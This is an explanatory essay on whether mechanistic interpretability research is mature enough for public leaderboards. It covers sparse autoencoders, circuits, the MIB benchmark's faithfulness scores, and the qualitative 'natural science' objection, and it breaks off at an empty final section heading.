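# Is interpretability too young for leaderboards? The objection from pre-paradigmatic science

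## What interpretability leaderboards and case studies are

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. Most of the field now studies language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find which parts recall a fact or choose the next word, for example. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives as a main reason for studying a model's internals that the model can pass every test of its outputs and still produce them by a method that fails on other inputs.

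Interpretability researchers disagree about how to judge their methods. Since 2025, some have ranked methods on public leaderboards, much as the rest of AI research ranks models. Others think the field is roughly where biology was when the microscope was new, and that for now, close studies of single cases, better instruments and better concepts matter more than scores.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

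Developers design the training process that adjusts a neural network's weights, but they do not write the algorithm the network ends up running, and in almost all cases they do not know what it is, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm can be very different from one a person would use. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

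The obvious way to interpret a network is to study it one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single unit whose output, its activation, is high for some inputs and low for others. If every neuron stood for one thing, researchers could label them all and then trace the connections. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried something like this on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found many neurons that are easy to describe, such as a family that detects curves, each at a different angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they checked for a shared visual element, they found that the neuron was instead detecting eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

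Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are common, and they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret, as well as the neurons hard to label. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and a researcher cannot tell from its weight alone which of them matter.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A network can fit many concepts this way because, although a space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions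 at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Most researchers now work with features instead of single neurons. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that is taken to stand for one concept and can span many neurons. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active when the model processes the bridge's name in English, discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese or Greek, or a photograph of it.

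Researchers disagree on the exact definition of a feature. Olah and colleagues defined it as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. Barez and colleagues define it more loosely, as any geometric structure in the network's activity that predicts a concept's presence and causally affects its expression. They also warn that a feature found for a concept may be only one of several representations of that concept in the same network.

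A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller trained system that rewrites a network's internal activity as a few active features out of very many. Write *h* for the list of activations in one layer on a given input. The SAE learns a large stock of directions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and approximates

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i$$

where the number αᵢ gives the strength of feature *i*, and nearly all of these strengths are zero on any one input. Training pushes towards two goals that pull against each other: the sum should come close to the original *h*, and few features should be active. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the idea to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The names come afterwards, from people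 (or other models) who look at the passages that activate a feature and decide what those passages have in common. And the number of features is the researcher's choice, which is one reason to be careful about treating them as natural objects.

Features and neurons do little alone, so researchers also study circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The car detector in InceptionV1, for example, draws on earlier detectors for windows and wheels, and its connections favour windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. Barez and colleagues separate two lines of work by scope. Some researchers look for the parts that sustain a capability across a whole dataset of similar questions, while others trace how features combined to produce the output on one prompt. Both call the result a circuit, but the two kinds of claim need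 different evidence.

Any of these descriptions could be plausible but false. The standard check is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the network's internal activity and sees whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic turned up the strength of the bridge feature, Claude's replies began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature can drive the output but not that the network relies on it in ordinary use. To investigate that, researchers often use a more delicate intervention called activation patching, in which they take a component's activity from one prompt and insert it while the network processes another. All these checks test faithfulness, which means how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

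### Benchmarks, fixed suites and leaderboards

The word "benchmark" covers several things that need to be distinguished in this dispute. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark for predictive models: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard the test as solved. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) gives a shorter recipe: split the data, allow anything on the training part, rank the models on the test part, and "let model builders compete".

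Both descriptions count the ranking as part of the benchmark. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, studied 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models and treated each as a separate ranking service run on top of one or more benchmarks. Their usage is more helpful here. In their usage, a benchmark is a test with a task, data and a metric. A fixed suite is a set of tasks, models and metrics held constant so that methods can be compared. A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their scores on a fixed suite.

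The separation matters because some objections apply only to published rankings. A team can run a fixed suite privately to find out whether its new method is broken, and never publish a rank. The worry that rankings pull effort towards whatever gets scored doesn't apply to that team. But someone who thinks the field does not yet know what to measure should doubt the suite itself, even if no one publishes a ranking.

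Interpretability benchmarks also score methods, whereas MNIST is used to score models. A method here is a procedure such as one for finding circuits, or for finding the feature that carries a given concept. The models are part of the benchmark, along with the tasks. Everyone has to apply their method to the same networks, or the scores would reflect the choice of network as much as the quality of the method.

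### The missing answer key

Ordinary benchmarks work because somebody knows the answers. In symbols, a model *f* receives the average error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i,\, y_i) \in D} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where *D* is the evaluation data, each *xᵢ* is a test item (an image of a digit), *yᵢ* is its correct label, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from that label. The labels *yᵢ* are the answer key. Take them away and there is nothing to compute.

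Interpretability researchers have often used the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to study language models. The right continuation is "Mary", so anyone can check a model's answer. Researchers have also published detailed accounts of how a network arrives at "Mary", which assign roles to particular attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. But there is no known correct account to compare these with. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is hard to validate a method for finding a network's algorithm when nobody knows the true algorithm.

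One could use published analyses as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six circuit analyses from earlier papers this way to grade an AI agent that analyses circuits. The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, and the researchers then examined where the two disagreed. An earlier paper had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that at each word it attends to the word before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading by the answer key would have marked the agent wrong on a point where the key itself was doubtful. Better experiments would not remove a more general problem they raise, which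 is that two equally valid explanations can differ in framing or level of abstraction. Four of the researchers (Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov) had also helped build an interpretability leaderboard, so some people who build leaderboards share these doubts about answer keys.

Gupta and colleagues created known answers by training small networks to follow a circuit chosen beforehand, then tested whether existing methods could recover it. Knowing the correct circuit makes the scoring reliable. But the networks are what they call "semi-synthetic", and success on them is weaker evidence that a method works on networks trained without a planted circuit.

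The remaining option is to measure an effect, which requires no answer key. Researchers leave the proposed circuit alone, replace the activity everywhere else in the network with substitute values, and measure how much of the original behaviour survives. This gives a score for any circuit in any network whose activity can be edited this way, which makes it very convenient for a leaderboard. A high score is evidence that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the test prompts, but it doesn't establish that an explanation of the circuit is correct, because it doesn't show what each part contributes. Barez and colleagues also note that networks often have redundant pathways, so parts outside a high-scoring circuit may still matter in unusual cases.

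### Two publications from spring 2025

Two works published a few weeks apart show the contrast. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), which investigates how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works. The paper consists of case studies, each a close investigation of one behaviour in one model, with its own evidence. It covers ten behaviours, according to Anthropic's summary. For each, the researchers build a replacement model, which is a more readable approximation of the network with features in place of some of its neurons. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the output on one particular prompt. Finally, they test the resulting hypothesis by intervening on the original model. They offer the cases as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some context,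 with no guarantee that it operates in others.

In April 2025, Mueller, Belinkov and their colleagues released *MIB*, a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They open by asking how anyone can know whether a new method is a real improvement, and they say they want to set lasting standards of evaluation. The benchmark is a fixed suite of four tasks and five models, with two public leaderboards to which anyone can submit a method.

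Both groups test and measure. Lindsey and colleagues repeatedly intervene on the model in their case studies, and they refer readers to a companion paper for a systematic evaluation of their tools. The groups differ in what they report, since each of these case studies presents a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku with its evidence, while a leaderboard ranks methods.

Whether such an ordering is worth having yet depends on the state of the field. A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers have no agreed objects of study, methods or standards of success. The term comes from discussions of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Olah and colleagues applied it to interpretability in 2020. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues called interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions", and conceded that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", unlike biologists'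 well-defined notion of a cell. They see this immaturity as a reason to put descriptive work first. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still counted the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's persistent problems, and they want benchmarks to fix this.

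## The case against early leaderboards

The best-known case against scoring interpretability methods this early comes from a small circle of researchers. Its three main texts are the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, the 2024 note *Reflections on Qualitative Research* by Olah and Jermyn, and the Haiku case studies by Lindsey and colleagues. Chris Olah helped write all three and Adam Jermyn two, so they amount to one position developed over five years, not three independent opinions. All three appeared before *MIB* and discuss metrics in general, so readers have to infer what they imply for leaderboards.

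### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues called interpretability pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn distinguished "normal science", done within a shared paradigm, from "extraordinary science", done without one. On this account, researchers without a paradigm struggle to be productive.

Two proposals for evaluating results were common at the time. Researchers with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark that would measure how effective a method is. Researchers from human–computer interaction wanted user studies, which test how well a method works for the people using it. Olah and colleagues thought that both tend to measure whether a method is useful, when the more basic question is whether researchers are learning anything true. They proposed natural science as a third model, in which a researcher makes an empirical claim about one particular network, much as a biologist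 might about an organism, and other people can try to show that it is false.

Their work on the curve detectors in InceptionV1 illustrates what they meant. They generated images that activated one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated it most, and tested it on artificial curves at many angles. When they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. They then found that the weights coming in from earlier neurons were arranged in a curve, and that the later neurons that used the detector's output responded to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found, and it largely reproduced the behaviour of the original neurons.

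These seven lines of evidence support one claim, and there is no obvious way to combine them into a score. Olah and colleagues admitted that the evidence does not rule out a rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons. They also admitted that claims about small circuits cover much less than claims about a whole network, though this narrower scope makes it possible to test them properly.

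The 2020 essay is about how to judge claims, and Lindsey and colleagues applied the same thinking to methods, which are what leaderboards rank. They wrote that their "qualitative investigations are ultimately the best judge of a method's value", and compared a method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on what scientists discover with it. On this view, a method for drawing attribution graphs is valuable if it reveals mechanisms that survive testing, and its score on a fixed benchmark suite is at best secondary.

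### What a single number loses

Olah and Jermyn give several reasons for distrusting scores in a young field. The simplest is that a summary number discards most of the data it summarises. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The sets have nearly identical means, variances and correlations, but they look very different when plotted.

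| *x* (sets 1–3) | *y*, set 1 | *y*, set 2 | *y*, set 3 | *x*, set 4 | *y*, set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 | 8 | 6.58 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 | 8 | 5.76 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 | 8 | 7.71 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 | 8 | 8.84 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 | 8 | 8.47 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 | 8 | 5.56 |
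| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 | 8 | 7.91 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 | 8 | 6.89 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 | 19 | 12.50 |

In all four sets, *x* averages 9 and *y* averages 7.50. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3.32 for *x* and 2.03 for *y*. The correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. Anyone who compared the sets by these figures would call them equivalent.

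The four sets look very different when plotted. In set 1, the points scatter loosely around a rising line. In set 2, they lie on a smooth curve that peaks at *x* = 11 and then falls. In set 3, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, but the eleventh, at *x* = 13, has a *y* of 12.74, where the line would put it near 8.5. In set 4, ten points have the same *x*, so they can't show how *y* changes with *x*, and the whole correlation comes from the one point at *x* = 19.

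Interpretability scores can mislead in the same way, because they are usually averages over many prompts. Suppose one circuit preserves 80% of a network's behaviour on every test prompt, while another preserves all of it on four out of five prompts and none of it on the rest. Both score 80%, but the first circuit misses a small part of the behaviour on every prompt, while the second misses all of it on a whole class of prompts.

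Mature fields have this problem too, but Olah and Jermyn reply that those fields have had time to learn what their standard numbers mean and where they go wrong. A benchmark's designers could also add a statistic, such as the spread of scores across prompts, for each known failure. That seems right to me for known failures, but people usually notice new ones by looking at the data.

### Careful measurement of the wrong thing

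A second worry concerns metrics that nobody has checked. Olah and Jermyn describe researchers who define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it very rigorously, with line plots and error bars. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that has the form of science without the substance. Measuring a metric carefully does not establish that it tracks the property.

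Their example is a mistake of their own, which Jermyn and three colleagues had described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Training a sparse autoencoder involves a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The usual penalty is proportional to each feature's strength α, so it also pushes down the strength of features that ought to be strongly active, and the reconstruction suffers. The team tried a different penalty:

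$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B\alpha)$$

The new penalty is close to the old one for weak features, because tanh(*B*α) is close to *B*α when α is small, but it levels off for strong features. With *A* and *B* both set to 1, a feature of strength 0.1 adds about 0.1 to either penalty. Raising a feature's strength from 3 to 6 adds 3 to the old penalty and about 0.005 to the new one, so the new penalty does almost nothing to shrink a feature that strong.

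The team compared the two versions on the standard measures of how many features are active at once and how much of the network's predictive performance remains when the autoencoder's approximation replaces the real activity. The new version offered a better trade-off between them, "often by a wide margin", but its features were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to features that were active very often, in some cases more than 10% of the time, which is a lot for a feature meant to represent one specific concept. They varied both parameters over a wide range, could not fix the problem, and put the idea aside.

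A leaderboard built on those two measures would have ranked the worse tool first. But in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same team recommended a training recipe that included a tanh penalty, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used one to train the replacement model behind its attribution graphs. The 2025 recipe also differs in other ways, and the team did not explain there how it had avoided the earlier problem. The penalty's return therefore doesn't vindicate the original scores, but it does suggest that the method that scored well was worth pursuing. Once the researchers had found the fault by eye, they could also measure it using the frequency of each feature, which a benchmark could include. This fits Olah and Jermyn's own suggestion that good metrics grow out of qualitative work.

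### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Even a well-chosen metric can only compare explanations that researchers have already proposed. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a rival theory by looking for a measurement on which the two differ. This works because they have a short list of serious candidates. Olah and Jermyn contrast this with a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain where the Sun gets its energy. Nuclear physics did not exist yet, so nobody had proposed the right answer, and a better test of the existing answers would not have produced it.

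Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point precise. If *s* is a score and *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on are the hypotheses under consideration, then

$$P(H_i \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(s \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator includes only the hypotheses on the list, so a score can shift probability among them but cannot give any to a hypothesis that nobody has written down. If *s* is very improbable under every *H* on the list, researchers have a reason to suspect that the list is incomplete, but they will have to find the missing hypothesis some other way.

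Lindsey and colleagues built their method around this problem. They wanted to look at a model with as few prior assumptions as possible, because training may produce mechanisms that nobody expects. They say simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once a researcher has one, but they expect that coming up with it will often be the hardest step. They report that their case studies turned up mechanisms they would not have guessed, though they call this a subjective judgement because they had not written their guesses down beforehand or run a blind comparison.

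Their uncertainty about their own tools is a related reason not to fix a test too soon. They think they will quite likely publish significantly different methods later, and they doubt that the features in their replacement model are the best long-term units for understanding a network. A suite that scores methods on recovering today's features could be out of date as soon as someone finds better units.

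### The signal of structure

If scores are unreliable, researchers need another way to tell discoveries from wishful thinking. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". As a standard, they propose the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations too complex to be noise or a product of the measurement, so that it must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet knows what.

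Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells, published in 1665. A faulty lens can produce flares and distortions, but not a regular honeycomb of compartments. They say the same of the weights between curve detectors, where people may argue about the interpretation but can hardly deny that there is a pattern. They compare this to an informal version of statistical significance. A significance test measures whether the data would be surprising if a particular hypothesis were false, whereas here the researcher notices a pattern no one had predicted and finds it far too elaborate for chance.

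Cherry-picking therefore matters less than usual. If Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported only the cork, he would still have discovered cells. This is a fair defence when the claim is only that something exists, but a claim about how common it is must also account for the dull specimens.

Olah and Jermyn themselves point out an exception to this standard. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Some methods produce strikingly detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the original image, so the structure is real but reveals little about the network. Olah and Jermyn conclude that whenever several things interact, such as a network and its input, researchers must rule out each less interesting source of a pattern before crediting the network with it.

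That exception covers much current work. An attribution graph depends on the prompt, the replacement model and the original network, so any of the three could make the graph tidy. Researchers cannot tell which one did from the structure alone, which is why the interventions on the original model matter so much. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends running the method on a random model to confirm that the result gets worse. Researchers can make both comparisons without a leaderboard.

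### The argument in four premises

Put together, the objection to early leaderboards rests on four premises:

1. Interpretability has no agreed objects of study and no agreed standards for judging results.
2. A score therefore presupposes answers that nobody has yet, about what to measure and what counts as a good explanation.
3. Early sciences, biology above all, advanced through observation, new instruments and new concepts.
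4. Leaderboards draw effort away from that kind of work.

The lack of agreement persists in 2026. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the competing definitions of a feature to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field is still largely qualitative and has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Barez and colleagues write that researchers compare sparse autoencoders on one set of measures and circuit-finding methods on another, and that it remains open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

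Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, and that it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice. Yet they think researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that the community can revise, which is much less than a ranking. Someone could accept those guidelines and still think that a score presupposes too much.

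Olah and Jermyn support the historical premise with the discovery of cells, which only much later led to measurements such as white blood cell counts. They write, "Once you recognize cells, you can count them." They also cite the lines in the spectra of chemical elements, which they say became quantitative only when Niels Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons. This example is weaker, because physicists had already been measuring the wavelengths precisely for decades. Johann Balmer published a formula for those of hydrogen in 1885, 28 years before Bohr explained it. In this case, careful measurement came before the concept and helped Bohr find it.

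### Who says that leaderboards displace other work

The three texts mainly support the first three premises. The closest any of them comes to the fourth is Olah and Jermyn's explanation of why summary statistics are so popular. They say such numbers are easy to defend because scientific culture treats anyone who presents data in a familiar format as at least doing science. The numbers also fit into standard charts, while richer data often needs custom interactive displays that researchers have to build themselves. This incentive could pull people towards scored work, but Olah and Jermyn do not argue that it has displaced anything. In 2020, Olah and colleagues remarked that the natural-science approach seemed less common than it once was, but they suggested this was because it is hard to make true statements about a whole network.

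Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) do state the premise outright in *Position*, which covers AI research in general and names interpretability as one of the areas where the danger is greatest. They borrow the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function later becomes important for another. Bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors, for example, became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also become important for a new purpose, but only if they survive the years in which they look useless. A researcher with an unfamiliar approach has to introduce it and also make it competitive on metrics for which others have spent years tuning established methods. Many such ideas, they argue, will be abandoned before they prove useful.

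They think the danger is worse where researchers cannot yet define success. Without a settled account of interpretability, a benchmark speeds up progress towards whichever definition happens to catch on. They concede that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented, and that industrial funding and computing costs also narrow what researchers study. Fazl Barez, one of the co-authors, also worked on Lan and colleagues' call for standards, so he evidently considers the two positions compatible.

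A forum post from inside the field, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a similar complaint about judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen safety measure, such as how often a model deceives. The author imagines one scoreboard for understanding and another for practical effect, and predicts that only the second will survive, because a change in the metric is much easier to show than a gain in understanding. This is one person's opinion, and it concerns practical metrics more than suites like *MIB*, but the same mechanism would apply to those suites.

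### A mild and a strong version

The premises can support two different conclusions. The mild one is that researchers should not yet judge interpretability methods mainly by their scores. It needs only the premises about missing standards, presupposed answers and the history of science. It allows researchers to use fixed suites and even consult a leaderboard, as long as they don't decide which methods deserve attention by rank alone. The strong conclusion is that fixed suites do harm now and researchers would do better to wait. It also needs the premise about displacement or other evidence of harm, such as researchers adopting worse tools because those tools score well.

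The Olah group holds the mild version of the objection. Olah and Jermyn say they are not against quantitative research, and ask only that qualitative results count as "first class citizens". The group also scores and compares its own methods. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often their replacement model's most likely next word-piece matched that of a small language model, and found that the largest version matched 50% of the time. They used the same measure to compare its design with simpler alternatives.

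Lotfi and colleagues come closer to the strong version, but they also want to keep benchmarks. They criticize a culture in which benchmark results decide what gets published and funded, and their proposals include publication venues that judge work by other criteria. On their account, a leaderboard that few people care about would do little harm. The strong version therefore depends on how researchers respond to rankings, and criticizing the metrics is not enough to establish it.

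### No scoreboard, so more caution

Some researchers agree that interpretability has no trustworthy leaderboard and see this as a problem. They point out that research on AI capabilities has an advantage that almost no other science has. If a new training technique doesn't work, researchers soon see this in its accuracy on a public benchmark, so they can move fast, use weak statistics and still produce something useful. Interpretability has no comparable measure of whether researchers have understood a network's internals, so those who work in the same quick way lack the check that made it safe. On this view, saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders all attracted more excitement than later work justified, although the last two may still have promise.

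In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. For instance, they disabled parts of the chip to see what failed and looked for patterns in its activity. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information. This doesn't strictly contradict Olah and Jermyn, whose signal of structure shows only that something is there. But the patterns in the chip's activity were real too, and they didn't lead to anything close to the right explanation.

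In practice, this means building safeguards into each study. Before publishing, researchers should ask where they could be fooling themselves and which concrete test would reveal it. Networks with known answers, like those Gupta and colleagues built, are an obvious place to run such tests. People who take this cautious view consider these networks very valuable, but they would not trust a method just because someone had raised its score on one, since success there may not carry over to ordinary networks.

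## The case for leaderboards now

Critics mainly object that a score presupposes answers nobody has yet. Supporters of leaderboards can reply that every comparison between methods does this, and that researchers still compare methods. Even the Olah group scored its replacement model against simpler designs. Other teams also score the methods they propose, usually with tests they choose themselves. So even without leaderboards the field has many scores, but they are on different scales. *MIB*, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, is an attempt to score methods on a common scale.

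### What goes wrong when each team picks its own test

Suppose one team reports that its circuits preserve 90% of a behaviour, and a year later another team reports 95%. If the teams used different tasks, networks or substitute values for the rest of the network, any of these differences could explain the gap, so readers can't tell from the papers whether methods have improved.

Barez and colleagues describe several problems. Researchers often report a few carefully chosen examples, or the behaviours on which their method does well, and leave out the failures. Many do not compare their method with simple alternatives such as single neurons or random activity, so readers can't tell whether a complicated method found anything that a simple one would have missed. Researchers also use different measures of success for methods that can do the same job. For example, sparse autoencoders, circuits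 and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a network's activity to change its output) can all steer a model, but their scores don't show which does it best.

The choice of test can even change the verdict on a single circuit. Lan and colleagues describe how a researcher retested the published circuit for the sentence about Mary and John using causal scrubbing, which replaces activity with activity from other prompts that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, so it looked weaker than it had on the original paper's measure. The result appeared in a comment under a blog post, along with a remark that the numbers were hard to interpret.

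These problems are a reason to have a fixed suite, but a team could run one in private. A public leaderboard also lets people who believe in a method enter it themselves. When researchers introduce a method in a paper, they run the older methods they compare it with, and they have little reason to spend weeks getting the best results out of those. If the leaderboard's test data is hidden, entrants also can't tune their methods to it, even by accident.

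### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB has one leaderboard for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a network represents a given concept. The circuit leaderboard uses four tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the question, and answering grade-school science questions. The four main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which range from 117 million to 8 billion weights. All four are small and old by the standards of 2026. A fifth network contains a planted circuit, so the correct circuit is known.

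*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for a public competition that used MIB later that year. The rules allow a model to be paired with a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks. This leaves eleven model-task pairs, with the easy and hard science questions counted separately.

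For every prompt, the suite supplies a counterfactual, a similar prompt with a different right answer. A counterfactual for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" could make Mary the giver, so that "John" is the right continuation. The evaluator replaces all activity outside the proposed circuit with activity from the counterfactual. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the network will still answer "Mary".

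Everyone has to use the same counterfactuals because the choice of substitute activity affects the result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, cites a finding that different substitutes can reverse the ranking of methods. Using the same substitutes ensures that methods are scored on the same test, though it doesn't show which ranking is right.

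Entrants tune their methods on public data. For each pair, they then upload either nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the network, or a list of importance scores from which the organisers can build the circuits. The organisers run the circuits on prompts that entrants never see. For the sentences about people in shops, the hidden set has 1,000 prompts, with names and objects that are not in the public data. For the multiple-choice task it has only 50, so small differences there mean little.

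The basic measurement is a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is how much higher the network scores the right answer than the counterfactual's answer. *N* is the whole network, *C* is the network with all activity outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with all its activity replaced. Suppose the whole network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", and with everything replaced it scores "John" 4 points above "Mary", so *m*(∅) is −4. If the network scores "Mary" 2 points above "John" when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

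This score can go above 1 or below 0, so it isn't a percentage. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means the circuit scores higher than the full model, and a negative value means it scores lower than the model with everything replaced. A circuit can score higher than the full model because some parts of the model weaken its preference for the right answer, and the circuit can leave those parts out.

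### Two scores with different winners

A larger circuit usually preserves more of the behaviour, so MIB measures faithfulness at many sizes and draws a curve. It then computes two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If *k* is the size of the circuit as a share of the network, then

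$$\text{CPR} = \int f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

A small example with only three sizes shows how the scores can disagree:

| Circuit size | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The trapezoidal rule approximates an area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. The gaps between the sizes are 0.4 and 0.5, so the CPR of each method is

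$$\text{A: } 0.4 \times \tfrac{0.9 + 1.0}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1.0 + 1.0}{2} = 0.88$$

$$\text{B: } 0.4 \times \tfrac{1.0 + 1.5}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1.5 + 1.0}{2} = 1.125$$

For CMD, the distances from 1 are 0.1, 0 and 0 for method A, and 0, 0.5 and 0 for method B:

$$\text{A: } 0.4 \times \tfrac{0.1 + 0}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{0 + 0}{2} = 0.02$$

$$\text{B: } 0.4 \times \tfrac{0 + 0.5}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{0.5 + 0}{2} = 0.225$$

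Method B scores better on CPR and method A scores better on CMD, with the same circuits and data. A critic can say this happens when people rank methods before they agree on what a circuit is for. The measurements don't determine which method is better, so the ranking depends on which metric people choose.

An advocate can answer that the disagreement already existed, but nobody could see it until someone wrote the metrics down. Two researchers could both have called a circuit faithful, one meaning that it does the task well and the other that it behaves like the network. Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR is more useful for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including any unwanted behaviour. If faithfulness means a close match to what the network computes, CMD is the better measure. At half the size of the network, method B's circuit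 fails to match it because the circuit prefers the right answer much more strongly than the network does.

The advocate's argument is stronger here, as long as people read both columns. The example shows that a single overall ranking would be arbitrary, but MIB doesn't have to produce one.

### What the entries showed

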